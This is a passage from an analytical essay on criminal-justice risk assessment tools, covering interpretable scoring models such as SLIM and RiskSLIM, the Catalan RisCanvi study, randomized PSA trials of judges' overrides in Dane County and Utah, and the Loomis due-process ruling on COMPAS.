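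The comparison with random forests is better evidence for Rudin's premise than the comparison with COMPAS, because COMPAS itself seems to be a fairly simple formula. The rule lists may also have had an advantage over COMPAS because they were fitted to people from the same county as those in the test. All of these methods were wrong about roughly one person in three.

A reader can find objections to this model within a minute. For example, it predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record or a 40-year-old man with three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues say they do not recommend these particular lists for use. The lists take no account of the harm done by false positives and false negatives, and they give only a yes or no, so a court can't tell a borderline case from a clear one.

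The lists are not necessarily fair, either. None of the best lists included race, even when the researchers let the algorithm use it, but they still produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history may explain this, since Black people in the data were younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. A court could see which factors a list uses, but it would still have to decide whether they are acceptable reasons for the difference.

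### Choosing whole-number weights

Developers often make a points table by fitting a regression and rounding its weights. This can discard useful information. If three factors each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns all three into 0, although together they add 1.2. Rudin notes that rounded tables tend to be less accurate.

SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model) makes the computer choose from whole numbers at the start. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013) sets out what it minimises, which in simplified notation is:

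share of wrong predictions + *C*₀ × number of factors used + *C*₁ × Σ|*λⱼ*|

Here *λⱼ* is the weight of factor *j*. Every weight must be a whole number within a fixed range, such as −100 to 100, and a factor with a weight of 0 drops out of the table. *C*₀ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter table. Suppose one table uses three factors and is wrong about 34 per cent of people, and another uses five and is wrong about 32.5 per cent. With *C*₀ at 0.01, the totals are 0.370 and 0.375, and SLIM selects the shorter table. With *C*₀ at 0.005, they are 0.355 and 0.350, and it selects the longer one. A reviewer can therefore ask the developer how much accuracy a missing factor would have added.

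The last term only breaks ties. As *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) explains, a table that gives two factors 2 points each can make the same predictions as one that gives them 1 point each. *C*₁ is so small that it never affects accuracy or the number of factors, but it makes SLIM choose the table with smaller points.

A later version, RiskSLIM, attaches a percentage to each total. Rudin shows a table that predicts arrest within three years of release from five yes-or-no questions about age and past arrests. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0 per cent, and a total of 2 means 73.1 per cent. The percentages come from the same type of logistic formula as the invented tool in the first section, with *z* equal to the total minus 1, so anyone with a calculator can check them.

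### A test on prisoners released in 2019

Singh and Castillo used an extended version of SLIM to build a possible replacement for RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons. They kept its 43 factors but coded each one so that a higher value was worse, and they allowed no negative weights. As a result, improving on any factor can never raise a prisoner's score.

Singh and Castillo trained on earlier releases and tested on later ones, which is closer to how a prison service would use a tool than splitting the data at random. The training data covered 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 and 1,958 people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended. They left out everyone else released from 2015 to 2018 because, at the start of 2019, nobody could yet know whether those people would stay out of prison for five years. The test covered all 1,881 releases in 2019, and 29 per cent of the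 people released reoffended.

They compared SLIM with the deployed model and with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The auditors at Dribia Data Research had recommended CatBoost as a replacement. Balanced accuracy in the table below averages the share of reoffenders a model flags and the share of non-reoffenders it clears. The next two columns apply each model's error rates to 1,000 released people, 290 of whom reoffend. The last two show the largest difference in error rates between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

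| Model | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 244 | 37 | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 35 | 331 | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| SLIM | 70.0% | 49 | 305 | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |

SLIM did nearly as well as CatBoost, which supports Rudin's premise with a much newer and larger dataset than Broward County's. Singh and Castillo conclude that there is little reason to replace RisCanvi with a complex model when a readable one performs similarly.

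The comparison with RisCanvi, the deployed model, needs more care. RisCanvi missed 84.3 per cent of reoffenders, compared with 17.0 per cent for SLIM. But it flagged only about 83 people in every 1,000, while SLIM flagged about 546. A prisoner who would not reoffend was eight times as likely to be flagged by SLIM as by RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is a choice about values. On ordinary accuracy, RisCanvi scored 71.5 per cent and SLIM 64.6 per cent, although a model that cleared everyone would have scored about 71 per cent.

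Part of the gap between SLIM and RisCanvi may come from RisCanvi's cut-off rather than its weights. In Dribia Data Research's figures, which used a broader label, counting the medium band as a warning would raise RisCanvi's balanced accuracy from about 56 to 60 per cent. All the measures Singh and Castillo report depend on a cut-off, so they don't show how much better SLIM ranks people.

The small gap in SLIM's false positive rates on the test data is also uncertain, because the gap was 30.1 points on the training data. Such gaps do not usually shrink this much on new cases. The test included few women, so the small gap may be partly due to chance, and a prison service would need to measure it again on prisoners released later.

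Singh and Castillo ran SLIM ten times for four hours each. Most of the improvement came in the first half hour, but no run finished the search, so they could not prove that SLIM had found the best table. CORELS had a much smaller problem to solve for Broward County, so it could prove that its result was the best.

### Models that are equally good but not the same

In three of the ten tests on the Florida data, the best list had an extra rule that predicted rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The hypothetical defendant is 23. If his two convictions are his only prior offences, the longer list predicts that the police will arrest him again, and the shorter list predicts that they won't. Both lists are easy to read and about equally accurate, so a court can't use readability or accuracy to choose between them.

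Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of a crime. For a given type of model, the set contains every model *h* that satisfies:

error of *h* ≤ error of the best model + *ε*

If the best table is wrong about 30 per cent of people and *ε* is 0.01, every table that is wrong about no more than 31 per cent belongs to the set.

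Singh and Castillo searched this set for tables that treated groups more equally. They started from each of the ten SLIM results, allowed the error to rise by at most 1 percentage point, and looked for the smallest gap in error rates. They kept the best tables from each search, 78 in total.

The researchers measured agreement about each person as the share of pairs of tables that made the same prediction. If 70 of the 78 tables clear a prisoner and 8 flag him, 70 × 8 = 560 of the 3,003 pairs disagree, so agreement is 81 per cent. Agreement averaged 91 per cent, and all 78 tables made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of people.

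Tables with similar accuracy can agree less often than this if they make their mistakes about different people. Singh and Castillo proved how low the average agreement can fall. If 78 tables are each wrong about 35 per cent of people, two of them might agree, on average, only about 54 per cent of the time. In Catalonia, the tables mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off.

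The weights, however, varied a good deal from table to table. Two tables might both rate the prisoner high risk even though one gives many points for a factor and the other gives almost none. His lawyer could read either table and identify the factor that contributed most to his score, but an equally good table could put a different factor first. Reading a model directly solves the problem of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the model's weights are the only reasonable ones.

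The 91 per cent figure is also based on only a sample of 78 tables from the set, which the researchers had selected for low gaps between groups. Other studies, including some on COMPAS data, have found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo did not check whether any table outside their sample would change a particular prisoner's result.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

When equally good tables give a person different scores, Singh and Castillo propose that the agency use the lowest one. The tool therefore flags a prisoner only if all 78 tables flag him. They base this rule on *favor rei*, the criminal law principle that doubt should benefit the accused.

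On the 2019 releases, the policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6 per cent. It did better on this measure than combining the tables, choosing one at random or using the highest score. The largest gap between groups was 0.5 points for false positive rates and 5.9 points for false negative rates.

The policy's drawback is reduced public safety. Compared with SLIM alone, per 1,000 releases it would miss about 90 reoffenders, which is 41 more, and wrongly flag about 197 other people, which is 108 fewer. Singh and Castillo accept this trade-off because a high score can lead to harsher treatment, and they point out that the deployed model misses many more reoffenders. A victim of one of those 41 people might weigh the two errors differently. The policy would also be harder to justify if a high score led only to an offer of help, because a low score might then exclude someone from that help.

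Singh and Castillo give two reasons why leniency did so well. Most people do not reoffend, so clearing the doubtful cases is usually right. The training data also left out people from recent years who had not reoffended, which may have made the individual tables too severe.

The policy complicates review, because a lawyer can recompute her client's score from a single table but needs all 78 to confirm that no other table gives a lower score. Adding a table can also lower a person's score but never raise it, so a prison service that wanted stricter results could keep fewer tables. A court would therefore want the agency to fix the number of tables, and the method for finding them, before scoring anyone.

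### The case for complex models

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018) made one of the best-known arguments for machine learning in bail decisions. They trained a large set of boosted decision trees on cases from New York City and simulated releasing the people with the lowest predicted risk. In the simulation, courts could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

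These gains were measured against judges' decisions, not against points tables. A simple model might have achieved much of the same improvement, so the result does not show that a court needs a complex one. The result also comes from a simulation, which did not account for resistance from judges or practical limits on carrying out the computer's choices.

Complex models are easier to justify when the input is text, sound or images. A points table can't use a probation officer's notes until someone turns them into entries, and anything that person leaves out is lost. Rosen and Culotta's network for court cases was less accurate without the clerks' notes, and the drop was larger than the accuracy gap between SLIM and CatBoost in Catalonia.

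Rudin replies that even image recognition can be partly readable. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head, with parts of its training photographs and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. But the network is much harder to check than a points table, because a person can see which parts it compared but can't tell whether it measured their similarity sensibly. She offers no comparable example for case files.

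Readable models also cost more to develop. Developers need to know the subject well enough to choose sensible factors, and finding a short, accurate table can be a very hard computing problem. A vendor has little reason to pay for this work if anyone can copy the finished table for free. Rudin suggests that governments or charities could pay for a model once and publish it.

She also proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would allow black boxes but require vendors to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

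The Catalan results show why the stricter rule could be hard to apply. CatBoost's balanced accuracy was 0.7 percentage points higher than SLIM's, and somebody would have to decide whether the two models count as equally accurate. The weaker rule leaves this decision to the buyer, but it depends on the vendor honestly trying to build a good simple model, which would compete with the vendor's own product. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by giving the data to independent researchers, as the Catalan Department of Justice did with Singh and Castillo.

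### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Rudin's argument assumes that people make better use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every version.

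People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra information overwhelmed those who saw the weights.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, in which seeing a model's intermediate concepts helped people resist its wrong answers when they judged emails. The two experiments showed people different kinds of information. Readers can check a concept such as "time pressure" against the email in front of them. A weight is a general rule, and people cannot learn from it that a particular apartment or defendant is an exception.

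The participants who priced apartments were not judges, and none of them had a lawyer arguing that the model was wrong. In court, the defence can use the PSA table to show the judge that one mistaken entry raised a score from 2 to 4. A judge who has a full schedule of hearings and only the table to go on may do no better than the participants did.

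## What judges and officials do with a score they can override

Researchers have tested how judges use real defendants' scores in courts in Wisconsin and Utah, and others have studied records from places where judges already had a tool. An experiment on apartment prices can suggest how people use a model, but it can't show what a judge does with a defendant's score. The two behaviours that matter most are overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information should count for more.

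### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a team led by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA at first court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the defendant's scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's affidavit about the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

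The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* According to the counts in the paper's 2024 version, when judges saw the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent when they did not see it.

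Seeing the PSA printout raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The rest of the agreement would have happened anyway, because the PSA uses many of the same facts that judges consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that figure matches the rate among judges who never saw it. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show that officials defer to a tool unless we also know what they would have decided without it.

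The printout moved judges' decisions towards the PSA's recommendation. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. Where it recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants with cash bail rose only from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent.

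### Did the decisions get better?

Nobody can observe what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so nobody can count all the judges' mistakes. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because the groups with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA release 1 percentage point more of these people on a signature bond, they must impose needless cash bail on 1 percentage point fewer.

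The preliminary data in Imai, Jiang and colleagues show how the calculation works:

| Decision and outcome | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

With the PSA, releases followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. Releases not followed by one rose by 0.7 points, which implies that needless bail fell by the same amount. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error in a trial of this size is roughly 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method and also found no statistically significant change. The trial makes a very large improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out one of a few points.

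These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. A court deciding whether to use the PSA should also consult the final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. They found little effect on racial differences.

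Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No group of defendants was handled this way, so the researchers could calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, they found that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. If one needless bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime, the judges did better. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

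The judges' freedom to override thus protected some defendants from needless bail. But the printout did not noticeably help judges pick the right cases to override. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the PSA only for defendants with high scores on all its measures would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

### The same tool in Utah

The lab ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. The table compares its figures with those from Dane County.

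| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In both Dane County and Utah, showing judges the PSA printout raised their agreement with it by about 6 points. When judges who could see the PSA departed from it, 70 per cent of their departures were more lenient in Dane County, while 89 per cent were harsher in Utah. Part of this difference may come from the local tables that turn PSA scores into recommendations. A right to override does not by itself protect defendants, since Utah judges used it mostly to require money bail from people recommended for release without it.

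The effect in Utah was also larger than the small rise in agreement suggests. Judges released 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 24 per cent when they did, an increase of nearly a third. The share of all defendants rearrested within two years was about 16 per cent without the PSA and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded from earlier research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. That fits Dane County better than Utah, where most recommendations conflicted with the judges' usual practice, so the judges had more room to change.

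Imai, Shin and colleagues also question what makes an override correct. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but a judge has to decide whether bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent risk of rearrest on release, and cash bail would lower this risk to 10 per cent for one and leave it unchanged for the other. A risk tool would give both the same score, but a judge would have good reason to treat them differently. The researchers propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores" that also account for what would happen under each decision, but they have not built one.

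In Dane County, the error rates depended only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond, so an override could count as a mistake even when bail would have made no difference.

### Whom judges override, and why

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a person's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from its advice. Departures associated with age, marital status and employment tended towards leniency, while those associated with race meant longer sentences for Black defendants.

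Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that racial bias may explain that last pattern. Judges could also have been reacting to facts that correlate with race in the records but that the study did not capture. A court could help distinguish between these explanations by requiring judges to record which fact led them to depart from the recommendation, then checking whether they gave that fact the same weight for white and Black defendants.

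Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always accepted the tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate is less reliable than the results of the randomised trials because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Judges may have imprisoned them for good reasons that the score did not include.

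Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that some did better than the algorithm. The court assigned cases at random, so differences between the judges' results were unlikely to come from differences between their defendants. To find out what the more successful judges were doing differently, the researchers collected further facts from the case files, such as aggravating circumstances, the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's recommendation.

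Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. The researchers caution that 62 judges is a small sample. Their results suggest that overrides can improve decisions when judges add a relevant fact that the tool lacks. An agency could use such findings to train judges, or it could add the useful facts to the tool.

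Judges can also misuse information that both they and the tool have. In the New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people facing a serious one. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it copied their general habits without the variation from one day or case to the next.

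Studies comparing outcomes before and after a tool was introduced show more favourable results than Dane County, but they are weaker evidence. A review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a tool (an odds ratio of 0.63). At that ratio, if 40 per cent of people were jailed without a tool, about 30 per cent would be jailed with one. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for instance because a court that adopts a tool may also be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways.

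### Experiments with advice

In laboratory studies, researchers can show everyone the same cases, but most participants are not judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who received advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but clearly less accurately than the algorithm alone. False positives fell for both Black and white defendants, although the advice affected high-risk defendants differently by race.

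Green and Chen's participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the algorithm every time, but judges in Dane County would have imposed more needless bail if they had copied the PSA. The participants had only a list of facts about each defendant, and without further information they had little basis for a good override. The judges had an affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole, after checking that the group was balanced by race and sex. Each person made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, in varying order. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each feature contributed to it.

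The cases came from the Broward County data, but the researchers changed them so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for Black and white people and for men and women. They also simulated the recommendations, half of which were wrong, so following them could not improve accuracy. The figures in the charts were randomly generated.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
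|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer, but a simpler explanation is the number of decisions each person made. With eight decisions, each person judged only four Black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess changed the accuracy for that group by 25 points. With 32 decisions, it changed by about 6 points. The researchers measured the size of the gap between the groups but not its direction, so chance errors could not cancel out between participants.

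An unbiased person who was right 60 per cent of the time would, on average, have gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported gaps are close to or below these figures. Daish and colleagues write that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference in a simulation they ran beforehand, but this simple calculation suggests otherwise. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would resolve the question.

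Among the people denied parole, the share who went on to reoffend also rose, from 45 per cent when participants worked alone to 63 per cent with the chart. The small number of cases makes this figure unreliable too, because a participant who denied parole only once in eight decisions could score only 0 or 100 per cent.

Participants agreed with the AI in 59 per cent of cases without the chart and 57 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since the recommendations were no better than coin tosses, a person who ignored them would have agreed about half the time. Participants therefore gave some weight to useless advice, and the chart's warning about bias did not clearly change that. The chart also made the system harder to use, and participants answered only about 60 to 65 per cent of basic questions about the charts correctly.

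### Can oversight fail without over-reliance?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. A legislature worried about a tool's mistakes may approve it anyway because it assumes an official will catch them. If officials can't, the rule has made the tool easier to adopt without making it safer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, depends on this assumption.

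Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the evidence less worrying. They see no sign that judges treat risk tools as a shortcut, and they note that the influence of Virginia's tool declined over time, whereas automation bias might have been expected to increase it. Evidence from New York City is consistent with this view. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice, judges there do not follow their assessment tool's recommendations. It also reports that the judges are not consistent across racial groups.

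These findings are evidence against blind obedience, but Green's argument does not depend on it. Oversight also fails if officials override often but in the wrong cases. A judge who rejects 25 per cent of recommendations at random is not over-relying on the tool, but she is not correcting its errors either. Overrides count against Green's argument only if they catch mistakes. Some of the 62 bail judges did catch mistakes by overriding, and the Dane County judges avoided some of the needless bail that would have resulted from following the PSA alone. The departures in Virginia that lengthened Black defendants' sentences are harder to defend as oversight.

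Officials outside the courtroom may behave differently from judges. Eticas found that Catalan prison staff rarely change a RisCanvi result. A bail judge has legal authority over the decision, may hear from both sides and receives the score from someone else. Prison staff fill in the assessment themselves, and a colleague or prosecutor may later ask why they departed from it. Judges may ignore a tool too readily, while prison staff may accept it too readily.

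The Catalan finding does not prove that the score influences staff. They may agree with the result because they have already put their own judgement into it by answering 43 questions about the prisoner. The Dane County trial could separate agreement from influence because it included judges who did not see the PSA. Catalonia has no such comparison group, but prison managers could create one by asking staff to write down their own rating for a random sample of prisoners before the software shows its result.

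Dane County's timetable shows that officials can adopt a risk tool before evidence of its effects is available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), is dated 18 August 2020. The county may have had other reasons for its choice, but it could not yet know from this report whether judges made better decisions with the PSA.

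### Testing access to intermediate values

The Dane County and Utah trials tested giving judges a printout with a score, the facts behind it and a recommendation. Because the trials tested all three together, their results do not show which one changed a judge's mind. The researchers also did not compare judges who could correct an entry and see a new score with judges who could not. The 705-person study of concept corrections made a similar comparison, but its tasks involved emails and sparrows.

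Merely showing a judge more values may achieve little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a simple two-factor rule best described about three-quarters of participants' bail decisions. A judge who relies on the current charge and the prosecutor's view may never look at the fifth line of a printout, even if it contains a mistake.

A trial could separate these effects by assigning cases at random to four versions of the report:

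1. No risk tool.
2. The facts on which the score depends, without the score.
3. The facts, the score and the recommendation.
4. The same report on a screen where the judge or a clerk can correct a fact and see the new score.

Comparing the second and third versions would show what the score adds to the facts, and comparing the third and fourth would show what the power to correct adds to the score. There is a precedent for varying only one part of the package: the Access to Justice Lab's *A2J PSA RCT Update* (2018) reports that Salt Lake County planned to test whether giving judges the answers from pretrial interviews, in addition to the PSA, would improve outcomes.

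Rearrest rates would be a poor measure of success in such a trial. Suppose 5 per cent of reports contain an error and judges with the correction screen catch 40 per cent of these. The screen could then change at most 2 per cent of all decisions, and the effect on rearrests would be too small to distinguish from chance. A better measure is the share of mistakes corrected before the decision. To calculate it, an independent clerk would have to check every file against the original records after the hearing. The court would have to tell the defence at once about any mistake the clerk found.

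Even this measure needs many cases. If a trial as large as Utah's divided its cases equally among the four versions, each version would have about 2,460 reports, about 123 of them with an error. If judges caught 20 per cent of errors with the ordinary report and 40 per cent with the correction screen, the trial would almost certainly detect the difference. If the screen raised the rate only to 30 per cent, the trial would probably miss the improvement. A study in which practising judges decided invented cases with planted errors would need fewer people, but the judges might read the files less carefully because nobody's liberty would be at stake.

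The software should separately record whether the judge opened an entry, changed it, saw a different risk band, and then changed the decision. If judges seldom open the entries, the agency needs to change the screen or give them more time. If they correct entries but decide as before, the score may not matter much to them, and better access to its inputs won't help the defendant. The software should also count how often someone replaces a correct entry with a wrong one, since participants in the concept study made such mistakes.

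Testing a tool that calculates named concepts from case notes would also require comparing judges who can correct only the raw facts with judges who can correct the concepts too. The useful cases would be those like the case of the prisoner with a place in supported housing. A caseworker who knows the prisoner would be a better participant in such a test than a judge who has never met him.

Judges may also carry habits from one case to the next. A judge who finds a mistake with the correction screen may later read the ordinary printout more carefully. Both versions would then seem to work equally well, even if the screen had caused the improvement. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges and examine how their behaviour can distort a trial's estimate of a tool's effect. A court could reduce the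 problem by giving each judge the same version for several months. The trial would then compare a small number of judges instead of thousands of cases, so it would need judges from many courts.

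## What American courts let a defendant examine

A judge can override a score she thinks is wrong, but the defendant usually has to show her why it is wrong. What he can examine depends on the stage of his case. American courts have allowed closer inspection of software that helps prove guilt than of software that helps set bail or a sentence.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three more serious charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

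The judge received a report on Loomis that included a COMPAS assessment. He scored high on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether a person should go to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

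Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that the judge could not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated his constitutional right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways:

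1. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the secret formula prevented him from checking the score's accuracy.
2. He had a right to an individual sentence, and the score described a group.
3. The tool took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three claims. On accuracy, Loomis compared his case with Gardner v. Florida, in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices saw a difference because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as his judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12), and he could dispute any of them. COMPAS also makes limited use of drug use, criminal associates and similar facts. The justices did not say whether he could check those answers too.

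On the second claim, the court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, but held that a judge could still consider the score along with other information. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

Loomis believed that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state maintained that the tool only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not settle this disagreement. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Because Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, the court did not decide whether using gender would violate that constitutional guarantee.

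### Limits and written warnings

Under the ruling, a judge may use a COMPAS score to help identify low-risk people for alternatives to prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. The judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

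These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who rules out community supervision on the ground that a person is high risk has in effect chosen prison. The court avoided this difficulty by finding that Loomis's judge had given the score little or no weight. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. A defendant may find it hard to tell from the sentencing transcript whether the judge considered the score or relied on it.

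Any report to a sentencing judge that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give five warnings:

- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
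- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low. The warning about Wisconsin's population is the easiest to act on, because the state could do the missing study. The court allowed for this by saying that the warnings should change as new evidence appears.

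### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that the developer of COMPAS had not designed it for sentencing and would not disclose the algorithm.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The vendor had asked to file a brief about the tool, but the court had refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her account weakens the court's argument that Loomis could challenge his scores, since neither his lawyer nor the state's could fully explain them.

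*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the vendor equivant's defence of the ruling, stresses that the decision was unanimous and that other factors supported the sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that without such tools, officials had often left questions about treatment and supervision to a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. This is a better argument, because a defendant can't inspect a judge's intuition either.

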